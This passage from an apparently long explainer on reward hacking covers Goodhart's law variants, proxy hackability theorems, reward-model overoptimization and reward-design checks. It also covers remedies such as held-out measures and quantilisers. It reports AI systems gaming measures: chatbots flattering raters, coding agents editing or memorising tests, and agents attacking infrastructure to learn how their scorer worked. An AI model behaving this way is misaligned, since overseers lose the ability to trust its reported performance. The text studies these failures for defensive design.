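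| Recommendations followed | Working software sooner, or a product the shopper would have missed | Recommend what people were about to choose anyway | The user, and the software that logs the choice | A randomised trial that timed the work, and sudden surges in web traffic |
| Time spent | Whatever the user came for | Make it harder to stop | The user, partly on impulse | Surveys, and users who kept writing only to repeat that they wanted to leave |
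| Lessons completed | Using the skill later without help | Set easier problems or give the answer | The teaching software | Exams without AI |
| User approval | Correct answers and good advice | Agree and flatter | The user or a paid rater | Answer keys, and people who became less willing to apologise |
| Tests passed | Software that does what the developer asked | Store the expected answers or edit the tests | A test program, which the agent can sometimes change | Hidden tests, and tasks that no honest solution could pass |

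In every row, software can record the count immediately, but the results of the real job appear later or somewhere else. Gaming raises the count just as good work does, so the evidence of failure came from another measure, such as an exam or a timed trial.

The failed measures differ most in who controls the count. Teaching software sets both the problems and the criterion for completing them, so it can raise completion without any change in the learner. A chatbot's count depends on a person pressing the button, so the chatbot can raise it by influencing that person. A coding agent that can write to the test files can make the tests pass by editing them, without influencing anyone.

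### Four ways a proxy comes apart from the job

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can destroy the relationship between a proxy and a goal: regressional (selection on error), extremal (extreme conditions), causal (broken causal links) and adversarial (adversaries).

Selection on error happens because no proxy is perfectly accurate. The highest-scoring option probably deserved a good score but also benefited from measurement error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. The weak judge's false ticks multiplied in the same way, because training favoured the replies it wrongly approved.

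A proxy can also be accurate in ordinary conditions and fail in extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. A medical answer of 2,000 characters may well be better than one of 200, but that doesn't make 10,890 characters a good reply to a parent whose baby has a fever. Moreish content can follow a similar pattern. In one version of the party-guest model, longer sessions went with happier users up to a point and unhappier ones beyond it.

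Lesson completion fails as a measure mostly because a causal link breaks. The learner's work normally produces both completion and learning, but software that gives away the answer lets the learner finish without doing the work. Clicks on recommendations have a related problem. A shopper who is already interested in winter clothes clicks on a recommended hat but would have found it anyway, so getting more clicks of this kind doesn't help anyone find more hats.

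Adversaries are people or agents with their own aims who respond to the measure. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The textbook's cleaning agent, if it brought in dirt each morning, would be doing the same thing. The adversary can also be someone other than the agent in training, as when video makers changed the length of their videos to suit YouTube's new measure.

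Manheim and Garrabrant say that the mechanisms often occur together, and the tests-passed measure is the clearest example. A wrong function that happens to pass two leap-year tests benefits from measurement error. When an agent edits the tests, passing them no longer indicates that the code works. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how their scorer worked were behaving as adversaries. User approval also involves several of the mechanisms. A rater's mistake is measurement error, but a chatbot that learns which users are easy to please and treats them differently is closer to an adversary.

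A learning agent can be called an adversary only if one treats it as a separate actor rather than as the designer's tool. The dumping cleaner has no model of its designer, so "broken causal link" describes it better. Telling the mechanisms apart matters in practice because selection on error leaves the designer with less than the score indicated, while the other mechanisms can leave the designer worse off than before.

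### How much of a high score is real

Suppose that an answer's score is its value plus an error. The two are independent, and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero. For an answer with score *u*,

expected value = *u* × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error))

Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If value and error both have a variance of 1, an answer's expected value is half its score, so an answer that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. If the error's variance rises to 4, the expected value is only a fifth of the score, or 0.8 for an answer that scores 4.

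Suppose a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With equal variances, the winner has an average score of 3.5 and an average value of 1.8. Choosing from 10,000 answers raises the score to 5.4 and the value to 2.7. With more answers to choose from, the winner's score overstates its value by a larger amount, but its value still increases.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a version of this formula and conclude that value would always rise with the score if the error it describes were the proxy's only flaw. When value falls as the score rises, the errors must therefore have a different distribution, or another mechanism must be involved.

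### Rare, enormous errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme results, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve, as with financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result of selecting for high scores depends heavily on whether the errors have a heavy tail.

The table gives the expected value of an answer with a given score. In both columns, value is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the error has a variance of 3. The error in the heavy-tailed column follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

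| Score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.2 |

At low scores, the proxy with heavy-tailed error is the better guide to answer quality. Above a score of about 3, answers tend to get worse as the score rises. A score of 10 requires either an extremely good answer or one large error, and large errors are much more common. A designer who tested both proxies on ordinary answers could therefore choose the one that fails under strong optimization.

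Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of value and its tail is heavy enough compared with value's, the average value of answers scoring above a threshold falls back to the average of all answers as the threshold rises, so selection eventually achieves nothing. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, the average value grows without limit, provided that value has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes the same contrast, showing that the effect is weak with normal errors, but that with sufficiently heavy tails the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

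Even the heavy-tailed case can't explain the worst failures in the table of six. When errors are independent of value, a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold, so keeping only the answers that pass can't lower the average value. Yet training on checklists halved the appropriateness of medical answers. That can happen only if whatever raises the score also lowers the value, as padding does when it makes a reply less relevant.

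Kwa and colleagues reached a similar view from their own data. They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous and they couldn't search every possible text. Gao and colleagues had still seen quality fall under optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and value are linked.

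A link between a proxy's errors and the true value can do damage even if the proxy is right on average at every level of value. Suppose the proxy makes errors only on middling answers, those whose value is within one standard deviation of the average, and scores all others accurately. If the errors are large enough, very high scores will come almost entirely from middling answers, no matter how light the errors' tail is. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes the problem formally without assuming independence.

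### What the measure leaves out

A proxy may measure some parts of the job accurately and omit others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when this does harm. In its model, the designer cares about several attributes of the world, the agent's reward covers only some of them, and limited resources force the agent to trade one attribute against another.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and adds the four together. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement.

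Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none can fall below 0. The table shows what happens as the system moves resources evenly from the omitted pair to the rewarded pair.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
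| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer gains at first because the system was neglecting revenue and engagement. Once the four quantities are equal, each further gain in reward leaves the designer worse off. Measurement error does not cause this loss, since the system reports revenue and engagement correctly throughout.

Here the loss stops when the omitted attributes reach 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if those attributes can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed reward that leaves something out eventually makes the designer worse off without limit. The theorem also requires, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each attribute matters less, or becomes harder to increase, the more of it there is.

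They also show that small increases in an incomplete reward are improvements if the reward covers the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use, and the agent doesn't waste resources. In the example, revenue and engagement were the right choice at the start, and the guarantee ends exactly when the four attributes become equal.

Economists studied the same problem in people decades earlier. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model that can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses. A bonus for one task gives a worker a reason to neglect the others. Suppose a programmer has eight hours to divide between writing code and reviewing colleagues' code, and each task is worth the square root of the hours spent on it. An even split is worth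 2 + 2 = 4. If the employer pays only for code written, the programmer spends all eight hours writing, which is worth about 2.8. A fixed wage does better if the programmer will do both jobs properly without a bonus.

### Could any proxy be impossible to game?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

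Some imperfect proxies seem to meet this standard. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans each room or leaves it, a higher reward never comes with a lower value. But if the owner rewards only the attic, the robot gets a reward of 1 for cleaning it and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth 2 to the owner.

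The safe-looking proxy fails once the robot may act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans only the kitchen with one that cleans the whole house one day in six and otherwise does nothing:

| Policy | Average reward | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only, every day | 0 | 1 |
| Whole house, one day in six | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The idle robot earns more and is worth less, so the proxy is hackable after all.

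This works because average reward is linear in how often things happen. For any policy,

average total reward = sum over all states and actions of (reward for that action in that state × average number of times the policy takes it there)

The dumping cleaner sucks up dirt five times at 1 point each and earns 5. If a policy is a random mix of two others, its average counts and reward are the same mix of theirs. Mixing the best policy with the worst can therefore produce any average reward in between.

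The kitchen-only robot earns one third of the maximum true reward and none of the maximum proxy reward. If a policy cleans the whole house with any probability between 0 and 1/3, the proxy ranks it above the kitchen-only robot and the owner ranks it below. To avoid this, every policy would have to earn the same fraction of the maximum by both standards. The proxy would then rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, so it wouldn't be a simplification.

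One other way to avoid gaming is to use a reward that gives every policy the same score, which Skalse and colleagues call trivial. Such a reward is like a fixed wage. A programmer on a fixed wage may still do good work, but an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does learns nothing from it. The paper's abstract mentions only this constant case, while the theorem also allows two rewards that rank all policies in the same order.

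The coin-tossing argument applies to agents that can pick a policy at random and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues use a geometric proof to extend the result to agents that choose each action with fixed probabilities. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. If the agent has only a finite number of policies, however, there is always a safe proxy that is imperfect but useful, as with the robot that either cleans a room or doesn't.

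The theorem doesn't show that training on a hackable proxy will lead to gaming. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. The definition also counts harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing reward would give a low score to an agent that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes, but training is very unlikely to produce that agent. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is arguably too strict. Their analysis covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

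### Gaming measured against a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) objects that almost every proxy in use fails the strict standard, so the standard can't separate reasonable proxies from bad ones. In its account, a designer imagines some ordinary behaviour, called the base policy, and picks a measure that tracks the real goal when the agent behaves that way. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Gaming occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did.

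In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the aim is to shorten everyone's journey. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The true reward, which penalizes travel time, was about 25 times worse than under the base policy. The same thing happened to a lesser degree in four other settings, including the control of a simulated pandemic and training on a reward model.

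The two definitions can classify the same case differently. Under the weak medical judge, the HealthBench score rose and then slipped, but it ended above its starting point. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore wouldn't call the overall result gaming, even though the later training lowered the score. The fall in appropriateness counts as gaming under either definition.

Their definition leads to a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

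true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) / *r*

The quantity χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy. If the agent keeps only half of what the base policy did and does each thing twice as often, χ² is 1. If it keeps only a fifth and does each thing five times as often, χ² is 4.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8. An agent with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1 has a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.1 and χ² to 4, the lower bound falls to (1.1 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.125, which no longer guarantees any real improvement. The agent may still have improved, since the bound gives only the worst case.

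The bound can't replace measuring the real job, because a designer needs some measurement of it to estimate *r*. The bound also covers only agents that do things the base policy sometimes does. If an agent edits its tests and the base policy never did, the agent is infinitely far from the base policy by this measure, and a high correlation offers no protection.

### Quality that rises and then falls

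Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers. They used most of these to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. Since the gold model could score any answer, they could track the true reward throughout.

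The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. When the method was to generate *n* answers and keep the one the proxy liked best, the curve fitted

gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures distance from the original model and grows slowly with *n*, while α and β depend on the proxy. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing from 10 answers gives a gold score of 0.83. The score peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.75 with 22,000 and is back to 0 with 24 million. The researchers settled on this formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log *d* in place of the last *d* in the formula.

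Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues link α to selection on error. They link β, which produces the fall, mostly to extreme conditions. For example, a proxy trained only on answers of normal length may learn that longer is better and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

The gold model is a proxy for people, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they need. The flattery in ChatGPT came partly from that gap. But the same pattern has since appeared where the evidence of quality was better. Two cases from 2026 are the fall on HealthBench under the weak judge and the decline in science scores that was slowed by randomly dropping checklist items.

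### Do more capable agents game more?

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, was an early study that tested deliberately faulty rewards in several simulated environments. Skalse and colleagues report that optimising these rewards led to gaming in five of nine settings. In some, true reward rose alongside the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. The study's main finding, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), was that more capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

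Gao and colleagues found no such effect. A language model with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both models, and their gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance. They tested only these two sizes.

Newer work hasn't settled whether more capable models game their measures more. In the 2026 checklist experiments, policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced false ticks at similar rates. But on the impossible coding tasks of 2025, more capable models generally gamed more, and in 2026 METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any previous public model.

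These results may differ because only some gaming takes skill. A small model can add another paragraph to a medical answer, so a larger one has little advantage. Gaming a test in a large codebase requires understanding a lot of code. If this is right, a designer should expect a more capable agent to bring new failures mainly where gaming the measure is still too hard for the current one. Gao and colleagues anticipated something like this. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

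### Why imperfect measures often work

Companies often train useful systems on imperfect measures, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that gaming had usually been avoidable in practice. If nearly every proxy is hackable, this success needs explaining.

Part of the explanation is that many systems stop before the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, where optimizing against an imperfect reward model still improves true performance. Choosing the best of a few candidates is an especially weak form of optimization. Training a model to imitate the best of six replies, as scored by a checklist, made its medical answers more appropriate, whereas training directly on the scores made them less appropriate. The imitated replies may also have been better already, so the strength of selection may not fully explain the difference.

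Whether an agent can game a measure also depends on what actions and information it has. For example, the cleaner may be unable to dump dirt or bring it in, and the coding agent may be unable to see its tests. The proof that almost every proxy is hackable assumes a very wide set of possible policies, but real agents often have a narrower set.

A measure can safely leave things out if they don't compete with what it counts or can't get much worse. For example, a calculator can be rewarded for correct answers alone, because producing them doesn't make anything else worse. An incomplete measure also works for a while if it covers what the system is currently worst at. YouTube's change from views to watch time was probably an improvement because misleading thumbnails were then a bigger problem than whether videos were worth watching. As the thumbnail problem shrank, watch time's failure to measure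 whether videos were worth watching became more important.

Finally, errors do less damage if they are small and unrelated to the quality of the answer. If a rater sometimes presses the wrong button, high scores become less trustworthy, but better answers still score higher on average. The agent can learn to flatter, however, if a rater reliably prefers flattery, even if that rater agrees with an expert as often as the careless one does.

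## How designers test a measure and what they choose instead

Designers rarely search a reward for loopholes before using it. They write one, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and adjust the numbers until they are satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 percent had designed their latest reward this way.

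### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in the field design a reward for a small task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a reward for each of the agent's four possible states (hungry, thirsty, both, or neither).

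The performance measure itself would have worked as the reward, because every available algorithm could learn from 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. But 97 percent of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent, and 53 percent submitted a reward that made the wrong behaviour optimal in at least one layout of the grid.

One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. Like most of the others, this participant had ranked the four states from best to worst. Each number looks sensible alone, but the agent maximizes the total reward, and the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Drinking earns about 0.3 a step, while walking to the food is risky. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of getting there without becoming thirsty. If it does become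 thirsty, it must go back for water, losing 1 point a step on the way.

When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the submitted rewards worked, but 47 percent worked when food and water were in opposite corners. A designer who watched the agent only in the easier layout would have approved many rewards that failed in the harder one.

Trial and error also tends to produce a reward that suits one learning algorithm. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm. In separate tests of 5,196 rewards, changing a single training setting almost completely changed their ranking. These results come from one toy task, but real tasks give a designer more opportunities to make mistakes.

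Language models can now do the trial and error of reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes a reward, a training program uses it to produce a policy, and the model revises the reward based on the results. Only four of the 30 design choices the researchers tested clearly helped. Many of these methods keep whichever reward produces the policy with the best benchmark score, so the search optimizes that score even though the policy never trains on it.

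Nine of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl scored above 75 percent by the benchmark's standard, but the only raters, two of the researchers, judged all nine unnatural. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch also scored well while pressing on the arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons. That force doesn't depend on the raters' judgment, and it is enough to cause severe pain.

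### Cars that should have stayed parked

Designers can find some faults in a reward by arithmetic, without training an agent. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and proposed eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table is faulty, and failing any of the others is a warning.

| What to look for | Example in driving |
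|---|---|
| Points for a method instead of a result | A penalty for changing lanes, even to avoid a pedestrian |
| Outcomes in the wrong order | A crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Too much or too little tolerance of risk | Driving pays even when crashes are frequent |
| A loophole the agent can learn | Circling to collect points for progress again and again |
| A missing outcome | The passengers' comfort |
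| The same outcome counted twice | A crash penalty plus the repair bill |
| Tuning by trial and error | All eight teams that described their process |
| An incomplete description | Nine of the ten papers studied most closely |

Knox and colleagues could calculate scores for nine of the rewards. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. Under seven of the nine, the car that crashed scored higher.

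The check on risk finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. If *p* is the share of trips that succeed, this happens when

score for parking = *p* × score for a successful trip + (1 − *p*) × score for a crash

Suppose a successful trip scores 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. Driving then scores higher on average than parking as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, this break-even rate is one crash every 55 kilometres. A designer who wanted the break-even rate to be at least a million kilometres per crash would have to score a crash at about −1 million.

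Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver does. One of the nine was for a racing game, where a crash matters less.

A huge crash penalty might teach a car that can't yet drive to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the car improves. A more practical difficulty is that driving involves too many situations for anyone to check by hand everything a reward might encourage, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

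Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the check on the order of outcomes into a score. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, and the designer counts the pairs that the reward puts in the same order:

agreement = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

This simple version assumes no ties. With the scores above, a car that succeeds on nine trips in ten and crashes on the tenth averages 4, so it ranks above a parked car, though a person would probably rank it below. If the person's ranking matches the reward's on the other five pairs among these four behaviours, the agreement is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

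When eleven practitioners used this score to choose between pairs of rewards in the hunger task, they picked the one that trained better agents 93 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent when they saw only the rewards. Their "expert" ranking came from the task's true measure, so it contained no human mistakes. The score also gives a dangerous disagreement the same weight as a trivial one, and it can't reflect a loophole that is missing from the examples.

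### Better numbers from worse search results

A fault in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, shows how a company can choose between measures that conflict. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which the fault gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10 percent because people had to search again to find what they wanted. The poor results also led them to click on more advertisements, which raised revenue per user by over 30 percent.

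Two of Bing's main long-term goals were its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, so by these numbers the fault was a success. To see what had gone wrong, the team split the number of queries into factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month, with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If bad results raise queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. If the users later get annoyed and have only 8 sessions a month, it falls to 17,600.

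Experimenters can't use the number of users to judge which version is better, because they decide how many people see each one. Queries per session is hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that people are struggling, while a fall may mean that they are finding answers sooner or giving up. Sessions per user is clearer, since satisfied people tend to return. The team made it a key part of Bing's criterion for experiments and recommended raising revenue only when doing so didn't reduce engagement.

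Sessions per user, like return visits to a chatbot, can rise if the system leaves a job half done. But worse results are less likely to raise sessions per user than to raise the number of queries.

The choice of measure matters more when a system learns. In his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's post *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing*, Microsoft vice-president Harry Shum observes that once a learning system is powerful enough, the proxy for user satisfaction strongly affects the results it returns.

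### Scoring policies that do no work

Before training, a designer can write a few policies that plainly fail at the task, such as the parked car, and see how they score. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the researchers wrote policies that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much reward as the best learned policies on the walking and crawling tasks. A designer can test a checklist in much the same way by editing answers.

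This takes a few hours and can prevent the crudest failures, but it finds only loopholes someone thinks of. The designer should also score good work done in an unusual way. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports eight valid solutions that a benchmark's checking programs missed because the solutions followed a different route.

Such tests are easy to neglect. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten benchmarks for AI agents and found problems with the tasks in seven and the scoring in seven. A loophole needs fixing even if today's agents ignore it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found that several agents did honest work on tasks where a shortcut was available, but a later agent might take the shortcut. The paper recommends repeating the audit whenever the task, software or scoring changes, so designers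 have to keep testing.

### Comparing with a group that doesn't have the agent

To measure how much the agent changes outcomes, a designer can randomly give it to some people and not to others, then compare the two groups. Any difference beyond chance is due to the agent. This prevents the designer from crediting a recommender with purchases people would have made anyway, or a coding assistant with time it didn't save.

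Intuition is a poor substitute for an experiment. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. They also describe two ways to test the experiment itself. One is to give both groups the same thing. At the usual standard of evidence, about 5 percent of these trials should show a significant difference, so a much higher rate means something is broken. The other is to check that the groups have the planned sizes. If the group with the agent is smaller than it should be, the software may be losing data or the agent may be driving people away.

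Experiments take time, and some people have to go without a tool that may help them. Experiments also show only the average effect, which can hide harm to a few people. Running an experiment longer doesn't always make the result more certain. For several of Bing's key measures, the uncertainty didn't shrink as the experiment went on.

### Keeping a measure out of training

A held-out measure can expose gaming because training hasn't raised it along with the reward, but only if the agent can't access it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests agents that try to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems. The agent being tested has no access to the test data. A second agent calculates the score with a standard program, so the first can't supply its own scoring code, and a third checks the record for gaming.

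*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* recommends generating new secret test data for every run. In the AutoLab benchmark, 19 of the 24 tasks with shortcuts had them because of flaws in the scoring process or in how it protected hidden information.

A held-out measure is hard to protect and becomes less reliable with use. If a designer trains many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best held-out score, the measure has become a target, even though no agent trained on it. The automated search for humanoid rewards selected candidates by their benchmark score, so that score could no longer serve as a held-out measure.

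### Counter-measures and hard limits

A counter-measure is a second number that should get worse if the agent games the first. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) describes a test of extra links in advertisements, which had to raise revenue per user without harming key measures of engagement. The links raised revenue but harmed engagement, probably because they took up space. The team then showed fewer advertisements per search, which removed the harm and still brought in tens of millions of dollars more a year.

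A designer can subtract the harm from the reward or set a hard limit on it. Suppose a change earns 5 points for added revenue but reduces sessions by 2 percent. If each percent lost subtracts 2 points, the change still scores +1 and goes ahead. If the rule is that sessions must not fall, the change is rejected no matter how much revenue it adds.

Limits protect only what the designer lists, and an agent rewarded for revenue has reason to push right up to those limits. A long list also produces more false alarms. If 20 independent counter-measures each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a harmless change will set off at least one about 64 percent of the time. A small trial is also likely to miss real harm, because the effect may be too small to detect.

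### Stopping early or staying near the base policy

Many kinds of gaming appear only after long training, so a designer can stop before then or penalise the agent for moving away from its base policy. The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved depends on the agent staying close to that policy. However, an agent that stays close also gives up good strategies that the base policy rarely or never uses.

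Keeping an agent close to a base policy helps only if that policy is reasonably good. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested this approach in four simulations where agents are known to game the reward. It did worse than correcting the reward, and the researchers attribute this to poor base policies.

The designer needs a held-out measure to decide when to stop training, because the reward alone doesn't show when performance on the real task starts to decline. Training may need to stop early even when the reward has been corrected. In a simulation of insulin treatment, further training on the corrected reward eventually made the results worse.

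### Choosing at random among good actions

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed another kind of restraint, an agent called a quantiliser. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by the proxy, keeps a top fraction *q*, and picks one of these at random, weighted by the base policy's probabilities.

Suppose the base policy is equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions. The proxy measures 999 of them correctly, and their values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The last action exploits a fault in the proxy, so it scores 100 but its true value is −50.

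| Actions the agent chooses from | Chance of the exploit | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| Top half | 0.2% | 7.4 |
| Top tenth | 1% | 8.9 |
| Top hundredth | 10% | 4.0 |
| Top action only | 100% | −50 |

An agent that always takes the top action is certain to choose the exploit, while one that chooses among the top tenth gets most of the available value and rarely does harm. When an agent chooses among the top fraction *q* of actions, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the base policy does something disastrous once in 10,000 times, an agent that keeps the top tenth will do it at most once in 1,000, even if the designer doesn't know which action is disastrous.

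However, the designer must choose *q*, and the best value depends on how common and how harmful the exploits are. The agent also inherits the base policy's faults and will usually miss the best action. The protection weakens over a series of choices. If the agent chooses from the top tenth three times in a row, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy.

### Treating the stated measure as evidence

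The remedies so far take the stated measure as given and limit the damage. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead treats the reward as a clue to what the designer wants. The agent assumes that the designer chose a reward that worked in the situations they had in mind. It then asks which goals would have led someone to choose it:

probability of a goal, given the reward ∝ earlier probability of the goal × probability that a designer with that goal would choose this reward

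Suppose a designer rewarded a vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it collected when it had no way to dump dirt. The designer could have wanted either clean squares or collected dirt, because both goals led to the same behaviour. If the two goals were equally likely before the designer chose the reward, they remain equally likely afterwards. The old reward therefore provides no evidence about whether a new model that can dump dirt should do so.

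The next table gives each policy's result over ten steps as a share of the best possible result for each goal.

| Policy | If the goal is dirt collected | If the goal is clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, then wait | 40% | 100% |
| Dump and collect throughout | 100% | 28% |
| Clean first, then dump and collect | 100% | 83% |

If the two goals are equally likely, the third policy has the best average, about 92 percent. So a cleaner that is uncertain about the goal would avoid the worst gaming but still dump some dirt. Scoring both goals as percentages is also a choice, and a different scale could change the ranking.

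The cleaner could do better by asking the owner. In an assistance game, a person and an agent work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The agent can learn about it from what the person does or says. An honest answer would let the cleaner reach 100 percent, a gain of about 8 percentage points. The cleaner should ask if that gain outweighs the burden of interrupting the owner. Unlike Composer's reward, an assistance game takes that burden into account.

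Both approaches need a list of possible goals that includes the right one, and a reasonable model of how people express what they want. The hunger study supports the basic idea, since many of the experts' rewards were right in one layout and wrong in another. But some of the experts' mistakes came from misunderstanding how rewards add up, and an agent would have to allow for that too.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a method that needs less prior knowledge. They keep the stated reward and learn a correction to it. After training an agent, they compare recordings of its behaviour with those of a reference policy, such as an older system, and note which is better. The method is designed to leave the reward unchanged where it already matches these preferences. Where it doesn't, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one. The agent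 then trains on the corrected reward, and the process repeats.

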